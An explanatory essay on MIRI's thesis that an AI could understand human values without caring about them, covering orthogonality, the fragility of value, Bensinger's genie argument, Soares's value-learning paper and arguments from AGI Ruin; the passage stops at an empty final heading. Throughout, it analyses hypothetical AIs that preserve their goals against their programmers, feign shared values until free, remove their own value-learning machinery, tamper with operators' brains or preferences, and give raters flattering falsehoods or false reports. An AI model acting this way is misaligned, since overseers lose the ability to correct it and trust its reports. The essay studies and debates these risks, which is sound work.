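# MIRI's view that an AI can understand human values without caring about them

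## Knowing what people value, wanting it, and how much there is to want

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI far more capable than people. MIRI's *Team* page lists Eliezer Yudkowsky as co-founder, Nate Soares as president and Rob Bensinger under communications. In MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), they and three colleagues argue that if researchers build superintelligence (an AI far better than any human at nearly every mental task) with anything like present methods, the expected result is human extinction. Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left, according to Gioino's *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (2026). Part of the argument in *The Problem* concerns motives. Soares and his colleagues expect a superintelligence to know very well what people want,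 but they do not think this knowledge will make it want the same things, and they doubt that anyone yet knows how to make it want them.

### Understanding, specifying, caring

An AI understands a value if it can predict what people approve of, want or would choose. It cares about the value if it chooses actions because they serve that value as an end in itself. Value specification is the task of producing a usable function or procedure that scores any outcome by human standards, and it normally falls to the AI's builders.

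In ordinary life, people can understand what someone values without caring about it. A fraudster may understand a widow's hopes better than her children do and use them only to manipulate her. Her children may care about her a great deal and still understand her badly. And hardly anyone who both understands and cares about a parent could write down a formula that correctly ranks every possible future for that parent.

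Decision theory gives the difference between understanding and caring an exact form. An idealised agent has a probability distribution P, its beliefs about which outcomes would follow from which actions, and a utility function U, which scores the outcomes. It picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), summed over all outcomes *o*.

P contains the agent's understanding of people, U contains what it cares about, and the formula doesn't copy information from P into U. Value specification means finding a U that people would be glad to see an agent maximise.

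In Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), a wheelchair user's mother is inside a burning building, and the only help available is an "Outcome Pump", a device that keeps resetting time until the outcome its owner specified occurs. Suppose that two agents replace the device, and each can start one of two plans. Both agents hold the same beliefs about the plans, and both are 99% sure that the wheelchair user wants the mother alive and would be horrified by an explosion. One agent's utility function is the mother's distance in metres from the centre of the building, while the other's is 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies.

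| Plan | What both agents expect | Distance agent's score | Survival agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firefighter goes in | 90%: alive, 20 m away; 10%: dead inside, 0 m | 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 18 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 |
| The gas main explodes | Certain: dead, 80 m away | 80 | 0 |

The distance agent blows up the building and the survival agent sends the firefighter, though both would have given the same answers if asked beforehand about the child's wishes. Raising their confidence about those wishes from 99% to 100% changes no number in the table, because neither utility function depends on them. The knowledge would be useful to the distance agent only if the child could interfere, and then only for predicting the interference and getting around it. Yudkowsky's device has an Emergency Regret Button for such cases, but in the story a burning beam crushes the owner before they can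 reach it.

### Hume's gap and the independence of goals

Yudkowsky connects the separation between knowing what people value and wanting it to David Hume, who observed in 1739 that moral writers slide from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, restates the point for machines: a utility function contains information that the agent's beliefs do not supply. He argues that a mind that prefers a galaxy of varied and mostly happy beings to a galaxy of paperclips must contain a comparison that ranks the first above the second. Reversing that comparison produces another possible mind, with the same picture of the world and the opposite preference. The same reversal works on whatever part of the second mind judges pointlessness, which answers the objection that this mind would notice how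 pointless paperclips are.

The general claim is called the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states it as the view that, in principle, nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. He uses "intelligence" narrowly to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, which leaves open whether a fully *rational* being would have to be good. He also admits exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

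Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, supports the thesis with a thought experiment in which aliens offer people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many paperclips, so an agent that simply wanted paperclips wouldn't need to have any either. Such an agent could also predict very accurately what humans will say about right and wrong. To the agent, these predictions would be more facts about its surroundings, sometimes useful for getting paperclips made.

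In MIRI's use of the thesis, "understanding" means only the ability to predict people, which the paperclip maximiser has in full. Some philosophers will object that nobody can grasp what is right without feeling moved by it, so the maximiser has not really grasped it. They may be right, but MIRI's claim does not require that kind of understanding.

A more damaging objection is that the thesis only concerns which minds are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend this modest claim and then assume a much bolder one, that the AIs people actually build will have motives almost unrelated to their intelligence. Bostrom did not assume the bolder claim. He noted that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal, including one that respects humans. But the paper is right that showing a kind of mind is possible does not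 show how likely it is. To get from "an AI could know our values and not share them" to "it probably will not share them", MIRI has to argue that sharing them requires a lot, and that whatever shapes the AI is unlikely to provide it.

### Complexity of value

The survival agent chose well in the table because it had only two plans to choose from. If it had a third, in which the mother is 95% likely to live but loses both legs, it would choose that plan over the one with the firefighter.

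Yudkowsky's story is about this kind of failure. The Outcome Pump does not accept English, so the owner holds up a photograph, has the device match it to the mother's body, and asks for futures in which that body is farther from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her corpse into the air. The owner then rules out futures in which the building's materials scatter. This time she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

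Adding more patches can't fix the problem, because each patch forbids a particular route, while the owner objects to the outcome. The owner discovers that objection only by imagining the route and recoiling from it. Someone who kept adding patches would end up writing a separate verdict on every possible course of events. Human rescuers don't need such a list, because blowing up the building never occurs to them.

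Replacing distance with a more sensible measure doesn't help much either. Her life matters, but so do her health and state of mind, and some of the trade-offs have little to do with her. Yudkowsky asks whether her rescue would be worth the life of the family dog, the life of a convicted murderer, or every surviving copy of a Bach fugue. He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

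The thesis behind the story, complexity of value, is that what humans value cannot be compressed into a short rule. The usual measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Because a brain is finite, a program of finite length could reproduce all of a person's judgments, but Yudkowsky claims that even the shortest such program would be long. Arbital's *Complexity of value* gives a rough sense of the length using the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake, and holds that nobody could encode the list in one page of Python. The list, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* reproduces, includes life, health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, and "adventure and novelty".

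This is more an intuition than a proof. According to Arbital, nobody can establish the thesis for certain without first settling what makes a moral claim correct. A hedonist who thinks everything on Frankena's list matters only for the pleasure it brings would have a much shorter program to write, though it would still need a definition of "pleasure" a machine could use.

In a 2024 comment on his old essay, Yudkowsky suggested that perhaps 13,333 bits of information have to get into an AI's preferences. He meant the figure as an illustration, and thought that anything from a hundred bits to a billion would leave the problem much the same. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and 13,333 of them come to about 1,670 bytes, or roughly a page of plain text. That is close to the single page of code described on Arbital as too small, which is a good reason not to rely on the exact figure.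 A page is easy to store but far too much to get right by luck, since a random string of that length has about one chance in 10^4,013 of matching a given target.

The number measures how much has to be put in, not how hard it is to do so. Yudkowsky allowed that nothing in his 2007 essay rules out people managing it by typing in 13,333 answers by hand. In May 2024 he added a note at the top of the essay to rebut readers who cited it as proof that he or MIRI had expected superintelligences to struggle to understand or predict human values. That charge is central to the later dispute over language models. He points out in the note that the story has no AI in it. This is a fair defence of the essay, because an Outcome Pump has no beliefs and so cannot have mistaken ones. The owner understands what the mother needs and cares about her, but fails to specify it.

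The task is smaller if an AI already has a detailed model of human preferences among its beliefs, because its utility function could refer to that model instead of repeating its contents. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that loading all of humanity's preferences into an AI can be no harder than getting it to pursue whatever those creatures called humans are trying to do. They still think present training methods can't achieve this, because "humans" and "trying to do" also have to refer to the right things, and the AI has to act on them in the right way.

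Complexity of value explains why short wishes such as "get my mother out of the building" fail, but it does not by itself show that "do what I would want" would fail when addressed to a machine that can work out the details. Bensinger discusses this second wish in his essay about a genie.

### Fragility of value

Something can be complex without being fragile. A photograph that has lost a tenth of its pixels still shows a recognisable face. But *Complexity of value*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, observes that someone who gets nine of a phone number's ten digits right does not reach a person 90% like the friend they meant to call. The fragility thesis holds that human values are more like the phone number, in that a small error can spoil the whole result.

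Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) is the best-known statement of the thesis. He argues that a future not shaped by detailed inheritance from human morals will contain "almost nothing of worth". He asks readers to imagine a mind that has nearly all human values but does not get bored. It finds the best experience available and replays it until the end of time. In a second case, a mind values the feeling of discovery or love but does not care whether the feeling corresponds to anything real. In a third, an agent makes genuine discoveries but nobody is conscious to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky says he is not sure such an agent is possible.

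Suppose that ten values contribute to the worth of a future, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A future that scores 1 on nine of them and 0 on the tenth keeps 90% of the possible worth if the contributions add up, but none of it if they multiply. Yudkowsky says that more than one value works like a factor in a product, but not that all do. In *In Praise of Boredom*, an essay from the same month, he shortlists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's expected value.

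Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not necessarily get bored as humans do. Boredom is useful because a creature that keeps doing one thing may be missing something better. But an agent can handle this problem, known in AI as the trade-off between exploring and exploiting, by sampling options of unknown quality until it expects to lose more than it gains by searching further. After that, it does best to repeat the best option it has found. Humans want more novelty than this strategy requires, which Yudkowsky regards as a peculiarity of our evolution. An agent without this desire can't be counted on to give it to itself. Arbital illustrates why with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he judges its effects by his current values. An agent indifferent to novelty would likewise reject a taste for it, because that taste would lead to fewer repetitions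 of the best experience.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the boredom case to show that an AI that shares most of our values need not produce most of what we value. They do not offer it as a forecast. In the book's supplement, they write that engineers skilled enough to give an AI every human value except novelty would almost surely be able to stop it before it escaped with the job unfinished.

Robin Hanson, the economist on whose blog the thesis first appeared, objected as soon as Yudkowsky published it. He commented that he had read all of Yudkowsky's posts on the subject and still disagreed with the conclusion. If good values are so rare, he asked, was the universe terribly lucky to have produced them once already? Yudkowsky replied that the luck is an illusion, because people judge the path evolution took by the values it gave them and so naturally find that it arrived somewhere good. This explains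 the apparent coincidence, but it also means that "worth" in the thesis is worth by human standards, so the thesis depends on how far those standards differ from those of other minds.

Yudkowsky gave rough likelihoods for this in the same thread. The AI he considered is a paperclip maximiser that grew out of self-improving code, or that careless programmers pushed past some threshold of competence.

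| Trait | Evolved alien species | Paperclip-maximising AI |
|---|---|---|
| Something like pleasure and pain | High | Medium |
| Human-style boredom | Medium | Low |
| Sense of humour | Low | Low |

He explained the first row by saying that natural selection produces reinforcement learning more easily than reasoning about consequences. One reader complained that he gave too little argument for the estimates, and they are best treated as hunches. His estimates for AI are gloomier than those for aliens, but the estimates are still informative because they are milder than the essay. If aliens have a medium chance of evolving boredom, then some futures with no human inheritance might be worth having, and the essay's claim about "any" such future is too strong.

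Wei Dai, a regular commenter on the blog, raised a different objection. He argued that many human values would survive without special effort unless a single self-improving AI came to dominate the future. Another reader replied that the survival of many values is no comfort if one critical value is missing, and that Dai had not addressed whether any value is that critical.

Dai's second objection is harder to answer. He wrote that people are not expected-utility maximisers, and that there is no principled way to extract a utility function from an agent that isn't one. His example was a program that picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. A utility function for it would need U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A), which is impossible. Others replied that one can always treat "choosing A when the alternative is B" as a separate outcome and score that. This removes the contradiction, but the function then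 only records the program's choices. If human preferences contain such loops, length is not the only obstacle to specifying human values, because there may be no single correct function to write down.

In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) asks what would have to be true for small errors in values to have such large effects. The closest thing to a formal argument he finds is "extremal Goodhart", a variant of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. The true utility function and a slightly wrong one may agree closely across the options an agent ordinarily considers. Extreme optimisation searches a far larger space of options, where the two functions can disagree. In the worst case, the option that scores highest on the wrong function is no better by the true one than a random option.

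The burning building is a small example of this. If the only choices are sending the firefighter and doing nothing, both agents send the firefighter, since in ordinary rescues farther from the fire means safer. They choose differently once the explosion is also an option. But distance is a crude proxy for a mother's welfare, so the example does not show that *slight* errors are fatal. Carlsmith regards the general argument as incomplete on the same point, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the correlation breaks down. He also cites the researcher Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's cases are a rather special kind of "slightly different", since each removes an ingredient completely. A mind with a somewhat weaker taste for novelty than ours might not do the same harm.

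Carlsmith then applies the argument to people. Some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with wonderful experiences inside a machine, two of the futures that Yudkowsky calls worthless. The argument from extreme optimisation, as Carlsmith reconstructs it, sets no limit on how small a difference in values must be before it stops mattering. Taken at full strength, it implies that almost anyone else's values would lead to a future that is worthless by one's own. Carlsmith does not believe that. He thinks plenty of humans, given such power, would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. If he is right, some differences in values are harmless even under heavy optimisation, and anyone who argues that value is fragile has to explain which ones, and why an AI's departures from human values would not be among them.

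## Why a programmed AI could know what we meant and not act on it

An Outcome Pump needs a complete wish because it understands nothing, but a superintelligence would understand a great deal, so its builders might hope to leave the details to it. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore turned this hope into an objection to MIRI. He criticised a scenario in which programmers tell an AI to maximise human pleasure and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. A machine too confused to tell human pleasure from a dopamine drip, he argued, would be just as confused about the rest of the world, including how to aim a weapon, and would never become powerful enough to threaten humanity. *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (Bundy, 2016) similarly argues that machines that are too dumb endanger individual people but not the species.

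Rob Bensinger's reply, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013), restates the objection as a dilemma. If an AI doesn't understand the instruction "be friendly", it is too stupid to be dangerous. If it does understand, building it to follow the instruction should be easy. Bensinger agrees that a superintelligence would understand the instruction, but he denies that this makes it easy to build one that follows it, because the programmers have to give the AI its goal while it is still too simple to help them.

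### What the genie is indifferent to

Bensinger's genie maximises the utility function in its code and is indifferent to what the programmers hoped that code would achieve. It does not refuse its goal, though the essay's title can suggest a servant who understands an order and ignores it. The genie may ignore a spoken wish, but only if nothing in its code gives spoken wishes any weight. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) describes the genie of folklore as likewise bound to obey and indifferent to whether the wish was wise. In a talk that the Future of Life Institute published, Soares dismissed as "misplaced" the concern that AI systems will reflect on their programmed goals, find them foolish and disobey.

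A commenter on Loosemore's *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* gave a compact example. Programmers want a benevolent AI and write a definition of benevolence, B001. What people actually mean by the word is something else, B002. The AI becomes superintelligent, notices the difference, and considers rewriting itself to pursue B002. It has only B001 to judge that change by:

EU(keep) = the B001 score it expects if its future self maximises B001

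EU(switch) = the B001 score it expects if its future self maximises B002

Suppose these come to 100 and 5, so the AI keeps B001. Studying B002 more closely might correct the 5 to a 7, but the AI would still use the same definition to calculate the scores.

### The argument from the seed AI

In Bensinger's essay, a superintelligence grows out of a seed AI, a weaker program that repeatedly improves itself. Its goals derive from criteria that human programmers wrote into the seed when neither they nor the seed could state human values exactly. The superintelligence could state those values and tell the programmers what they should have written, but by the time it exists, its goals are already in place. As with B001, its new knowledge gives it no reason to replace them.

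Bensinger argues that programmers can't avoid the problem by telling the seed to replace its old values with good ones once it knows what good is, because they would have to code that instruction too. The seed doesn't start out knowing what "good" means, so the code must contain some test for goodness, and the AI will rewrite itself into whatever passes that test. If the test is even slightly wrong, the AI will skillfully pursue the wrong thing, and to get it right the programmers would have to solve the very problem they hoped to hand over to the AI.

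This last step is true almost by definition, but a reliable pointer to human values might be far shorter than a description of them, as Yudkowsky and Soares later accepted. Bensinger shows that someone has to build the pointer, but not that building it is as hard as writing the values out.

He also lists seven difficulties with programming an AI to follow the real meaning of its instructions. One is that a seed AI that can't yet understand English cannot act on "start understanding what I mean", so its programmers have to give it that understanding some other way. Another is that teaching a machine the full meaning of "be friendly" may take as much work as programming friendliness directly. Both difficulties concern getting a machine to understand us, and within two years there was reason to think this was easier than it had seemed. Sotala (2015), in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*,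 pointed to a learning algorithm that was trained to judge whether English sentences were valid and, as a side effect, built an internal representation that captured many regularities of the world.

Bensinger's worry about the word "do" in "do what you're told" remains even if an AI understands us better. A good assistant carrying out a request also respects many things the speaker never mentions, such as how much damage is acceptable along the way. An AI could know all of this and still give it the wrong weight when choosing what to do. This is the most lasting of the seven difficulties because it concerns the AI's motives.

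### How well the premises hold up

The seed AI argument is strongest if the machine's growth is sudden. Otherwise there may be a long middle stage in which the AI understands people well and its programmers can still rewrite its goals, using its knowledge to write better ones. Bensinger's argument depends on this stage being missing or useless, and Sotala describes two ways that could happen. The AI might become intelligent so quickly that people have not finished teaching it their values. Or an AI that already has the wrong values might realise that its makers would change them if they knew, and act as though it shared theirs until it was free. Such deception could make even a long middle stage useless, but only if the AI's values had already gone wrong and it was good enough at hiding them.

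Bensinger gives several reasons to expect powerful AI to arrive before anyone can state human values well enough. He observes that far more people work on making AI capable than on making it friendly, and that intelligence is useful for almost any goal while friendliness is not. He adds that programming skill can grow through trial and error, because it quickly becomes clear whether a program works. Such feedback is much harder to set up for ethical dilemmas. These are good reasons, but he also calls friendliness an all-or-nothing target, which relies on the fragility thesis and so shares its gaps. He also claims that a half-good AI editing its own morals is at least as likely to get worse as to get better. That fits poorly with the rest of his case, since an AI that judges every change by its present values would normally keep those values.

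For an expected-utility maximiser, the claim that understanding gives no reason to change goals is close to a theorem, though it has exceptions. If the programmers will shut down any machine that keeps B001, switching to B002 might score higher even by B001. Pretending to switch would score higher still, if the AI could avoid detection. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, therefore expect agents to protect their preferences by default, even against their programmers' intentions. But people sometimes revise what they value after learning something, and an AI that was not a strict maximiser might do so too. Loosemore pursues this point in his later work.

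### The charge of incoherence

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that the machines in MIRI's scenarios contradict themselves. Any superintelligence would know that its concepts have fuzzy edges, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it has to cut its searches short. In the scenario, its programmers tell it that its plan to put people on dopamine drips results from a design error, and all the evidence supports them. The scenario only works if the machine replies that it doesn't care. Loosemore says such a machine follows a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", which means it acts as though its reasoning can't fail even though it knows otherwise.

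The B001 example answers this version. The AI can agree with everything the programmers say about their intentions and its own fallibility without holding any false or contradictory beliefs. As a commenter put it in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, the machine may be quite humble about its logical beliefs, but it never doubts its goal.

Loosemore has a better argument, which doesn't depend on a logical contradiction. He argues that an AI that ignores overwhelming evidence about the dopamine drip probably ignored evidence in the same way throughout its development, and so could hardly have become superintelligent. Sotala, who had written for MIRI and at first missed the point, developed this into an example. Programmers give an AI a series of increasingly open-ended tasks, such as putting a red block on a green one, turning off the lights in the room, and writing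 a sonnet. To do any of them properly, it has to use a lot of context about what the programmers want. An AI that ignored such context when told to make people happy would have ignored it in earlier tasks too, and might have written a sonnet when told to stack the blocks.

Sotala accepted the criticism, which seriously weakens the dopamine drip as a forecast. It also identifies a design assumption in MIRI's scenarios, which is that the AI's goal stays separate from its growing knowledge. Loosemore regards this separation as bad engineering and prefers a mind in which thousands of weak constraints shape every decision together, so that no single faulty definition can take over. He notes that about seven billion people already have minds of this kind, while nobody has built a general intelligence that keeps its goal and knowledge separate.

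His alternative shows that the design is optional, but not that the constraints would have the right content. His own example is people, and some people are fraudsters who understand their victims well. Passing the tests is also weaker evidence than it looks, because an AI could use context about its programmers' wishes either because it cares about them or because pleasing them currently serves some other goal. Sotala once talked with someone very high on the psychopathy spectrum who had been socially successful, even charismatic, while believing until a rather late age that crying was just a strategy for getting sympathy.

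Loosemore also proposed a safeguard, "checking code" that compares the AI's plans with what the programmers now say they intended. Yudkowsky had called something similar an extremely good idea, but warned that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why an AI that must check before acting would rewire anyone before checking. Yudkowsky's warning is right for an AI that maximises approval, since tampering with the programmers can raise it. Loosemore is right that if every action needs approval first, tampering would need it too. But someone still has to define what counts as an action and what counts as honest approval, which is a smaller specification problem of the same kind.

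A further objection is that Bensinger's premises describe programmers who write a utility function by hand. Readers of Soares's announcement of *The Value Learning Problem* noticed that a passage there similarly assumed the AI would represent its goals as a utility function. The seed argument therefore shows how one kind of machine would behave, but is little evidence of how likely anyone is to build one. MIRI needs a separate argument for goals that come from training. A more modest requirement still applies to trained systems. Something in the way an AI is built has to connect its knowledge of human values to its choices, and people have to put that connection in place while they can still correct the system.

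### Learning what to value

In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) looks for ways to make an AI act on human values without writing them all by hand. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presented the paper as the last of six that set out the institute's research agenda. The paper opens with the example of a superintelligence told to find a process that removes cancerous cells from a human body without harming the human. Nothing in that goal rules out stealing resources, covering the biosphere with robotic laboratories, or kidnapping people to experiment on.

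The machine might realise that its makers did not want this. Soares says that it would still not be compelled to act on that knowledge, and compares it to people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. Some readers of the announcement pointed out that many people do condemn contraception because of what they take to be sex's natural purpose. The comparison still holds, because it requires only that learning of a purpose does not force anyone to adopt it. Soares concludes that a safe system would have to learn in detail what people value and "be motivated by this knowledge".

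Soares and Fallenstein explain that directly programming a rule that picks out cats in images is implausibly difficult, but people can build a system that learns to do it from examples. Perhaps an AI could learn human values in the same way. But it would have to search for the outcomes it rates highest, not just classify pictures as a cat recogniser does, and those outcomes may look nothing like the examples it learned from.

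*Learning values versus learning knowledge* makes a related point with chocolate bars. An AI that only wants to understand people benefits from learning exactly what they mean by "chocolate bar". An AI whose goal is to *make* chocolate bars, and whose programmers left it to complete the definition, benefits from choosing whatever is easiest to make. It might keep a second, accurate concept for conversation. Loosemore replied that the author had "rigged the example to explode" by leaving the definition open and letting the AI exploit the gap. He is right that a designer could instead tell the AI to find out what people mean. The author answered that the programmers must write this instruction too, before the AI understands the symbols in it, and that nobody had yet shown how.

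#### Ambiguous examples

Soares's learner rates the outcomes of its possible actions and adjusts those ratings using labelled examples. Suppose its teachers use real cases, rating happy people high and pointless suffering low. The simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable. The system could then fill the world with animatronic figures that imitate joy, which its teachers never thought to label as worthless.

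Soares illustrates the danger with an old parable of machine learning. A program was trained to tell photographs of woods with hidden tanks from photographs of empty woods. It did very well on pictures held back from training but failed on newly taken ones. The photographer had photographed the empty woods on a sunny day and the tanks on a cloudy day, so the program had learned to recognise brightness.

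He wants the learner to notice which features its examples leave open and ask about them. But the possible questions are endless. He imagines a system that spends a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about elevation, and doesn't ask whether brains are necessary until long after the programmers have lost interest.

#### A changing picture of the world

Even an unambiguous goal can fail when the AI's model of physics improves. In Soares's example, programmers want an AI to make diamond, and they label outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The AI then discovers that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Its new model doesn't have carbon atoms as basic objects, so nothing in the model counts toward the goal.

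Suppose it is 99.9% confident in the new physics, and D(*a*) is the amount of diamond that action *a* would produce if the old physics were true after all. Then

EU(*a*) = 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × D(*a*).

The first term is zero for every action, so the AI chooses entirely by a theory it considers almost certainly false. The AI needs a way to recognise that a nucleus with six protons is what its teachers meant by carbon. Soares calls this problem ontology identification. It is harder for human values, because "person" and "freedom" are much less clearly defined than "carbon".

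#### Modelling the operators

An AI that models people well could probably work out that they care more about brains than about breezes. Soares therefore considers a "do what I mean" design, which Bensinger's critics had asked for. In this design, the programmers mark part of the AI's world model as the operator, write rules that extract the operator's preferences from it, and use those preferences to set the ratings.

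The rules for inferring an operator's preferences can go wrong in ways that knowledge of people does not fix. Some existing methods infer preferences over what the operator *observes*. In Soares's example, an operator has a friend who must go into hiding. The AI can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that all is well, and use the resources it saved to improve the operator's life. An operator who trusts the report may prefer what they observe when the AI abandons the friend. The AI could also change the operator's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. Soares says that simply banning the AI from influencing the operator won't work, because every question it asks influences them a little.

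#### Wanting to go on learning

Even a system built to learn human values needs a motive to keep learning them. The system that currently gives high ratings to animatronic figures predicts that more training data will lower those ratings, and that it will then build fewer figures. If it can remove its own value-learning machinery, its present ratings favour doing so. This applies Bensinger's argument about later understanding to a machine designed to learn values. Soares wants AI systems to be "corrigible", meaning that they don't resist or manipulate the people correcting them, and says that no complete proposal for this existed when he wrote.

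In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) worked on the same problem. An agent's existing values affect how willing it is to learn new ones, and may lead it to manipulate the learning process. He reports a full solution for agents that hold a probability distribution over possible utility functions, but warns that the solution may be too restrictive because nobody yet knew of general agents with the features it requires.

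## Why training could produce understanding without caring

Bensinger's seed AI and Soares's value learner both have their goals stored in a part of the program that someone designed, but today's AI systems have no such part. Their builders start with a neural network, a huge set of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output, and choose a loss function to score the outputs. A procedure called gradient descent then repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the score. Any goals the finished network has are a by-product of this process, and nobody can find them by reading the code.

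Training like this avoids the seed AI's main handicap, because a network trained to predict human text learns a lot about people before anyone tries to give it a goal. Its builders still have to give it the right goal. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, argues that training is a poor tool for this.

### What training selects for

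In item 16 of the list, Yudkowsky argues that training hard on an exact loss function does not produce an AI that represents this function internally and keeps pursuing it in new circumstances. Gradient descent keeps whatever raised the score, and many different internal mechanisms can raise it equally well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a well-known small example in which a game-playing agent, rewarded for collecting a coin, learned to run to the right. As long as the coin was at the right-hand end of the level, this behavior looked the same as seeking the coin. In item 17, Yudkowsky adds that developers can score only what a network does, and have no general method for giving it a chosen goal or checking that it has that goal.

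According to item 21, training corrects an AI's beliefs more reliably than its goals. When a network's picture of the world is wrong, its predictions fail, its score gets worse, and gradient descent corrects the error. Questions about the world also have more or less one set of right answers, so skill at finding some of them helps with the rest. Goals have no such set of right answers, and if a goal leads to good behaviour in every training case but terrible behaviour elsewhere, nothing in training corrects it. Yudkowsky concludes in item 22 that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good conduct will.

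Items 18 to 20 deal with a network that comes to want exactly what its training measured. The measurements often come from people, who make predictable mistakes and can be deceived. Suppose raters compare answers to 1,000 questions, and prefer the true answer in 980 cases and a flattering falsehood in the other 20. A network that always tells the truth scores 980, while one that always gives the answer raters prefer scores 1,000, so gradient descent favours the second. The second network also has to understand people better, because it must know which 20 falsehoods the raters will fall for.

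Builders can correct such errors as they find them, but Yudkowsky thinks this stops working once an AI is strong enough to kill people. He argues in item 10 that builders have to train the AI before that point, and that what it learns must still hold afterward.

### The example of evolution

Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection optimised our ancestors only for passing on their genes, yet it produced people who hardly ever want that for its own sake. They understand what sex evolved for and use contraception anyway. Soares's value-learning paper used contraception only to show that people can learn a purpose without adopting it. *AGI Ruin* uses the example to support a stronger claim, that a powerful optimiser can work on a simple, exact criterion and produce general intelligence without producing a desire to meet that criterion.

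In item 15, Yudkowsky roughly estimates that people took up farming 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise in ability, and says their behaviour still served their genes well at that point. Contraception came later, in a burst of new technology, so someone checking on humanity at almost any earlier date would have found nothing wrong.

Yudkowsky and Soares restate the argument for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that engineers grow AIs more than they build them, and don't get what they train for. In one of their examples, a taste for sweetness once led people to energy-rich food, and now also leads them to sucralose, a sweetener that supplies almost no energy. Someone who knew only that evolution favoured eating energy-rich food would not have predicted this. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's preferences to be related to its training in a similarly complicated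 way, so that nobody can say in advance what a superintelligence would make to satisfy them.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope objects in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that evolution is a poor comparison for gradient descent. ("Sharp left turn" is Soares's name for the point at which an AI's abilities outrun its good behaviour.) Gradient descent adjusts the network itself, whereas evolution adjusts genes, which set up a brain that then does most of its learning during one lifetime. On Pope's account, a modern person is a new training run on different data, which can be expected to produce different desires, rather than someone trained in the ancestral environment and then released into a world with contraceptives.

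Pope is right about the mechanism, and training also differs from evolution in another way. Evolution could not make our ancestors want genetic fitness because they had no concept of it, but a language model has concepts of honesty and human welfare before its builders start training its conduct. Yudkowsky anticipated part of this reply in item 15, where he wrote that evolution was the one known case of an outer optimiser producing a general intelligence, and so deserved more weight than cases that had produced nothing of the kind. But a single case with a different mechanism can show only that minds may come to understand what shaped them without wanting it, and is little evidence of how often gradient descent will have that result.

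### Whether training corrects bad goals

Item 21 was criticized in the comments on a 2023 post by Matthew Barnett, who argued that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, should make MIRI more hopeful. Bensinger defended it by arguing that reality "bites back" when an AI reasons badly, because the AI will make mistakes in psychology, economics and astrophysics alike, whereas an AI can be less moral without being any worse at economics or astrophysics.

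One commenter replied that this holds only if nobody trains for morality, since builders choose the loss function. If half of the training examples and half of the tests reward doing the right thing, the network loses points for bad conduct just as it does for false beliefs. The feedback also gets finer as training goes on. For example, a network that has learned never to lie, even to Nazis, will lose points on that case and learn the exception.

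Bensinger answered with the example of an AI whose builders want it to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. Suppose that training instead gives it the goal of calculating as many digits of pi as possible, and the belief that making diamonds is the best way to do that, perhaps because it has worked out what its programmers want. It will make diamonds just as diligently as an AI that wants them for their own sake. Both get the same score, so the loss function cannot favour either. He added that getting better at one Atari game tends to make an AI better at others but does not make it care more about diamonds.

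The commenter is right that training can penalise bad conduct, but it cannot penalise a bad goal that never shows in conduct, as Bensinger says. They disagree about how often training will produce such goals. The pi calculator needs a lasting goal of its own and has to work out that good behaviour serves it. An AI that simply wants diamonds needs neither, which is a reason to expect gradient descent to find the direct motive first, at least in a weak network. That reason is weaker for a capable network that already knows how AI companies score their models, because it has much less to learn before it can behave well strategically. Where raters make mistakes, as in the example of the 1,000 answers, the wrong goal scores higher than the right one.

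### Faces and other fuzzy concepts

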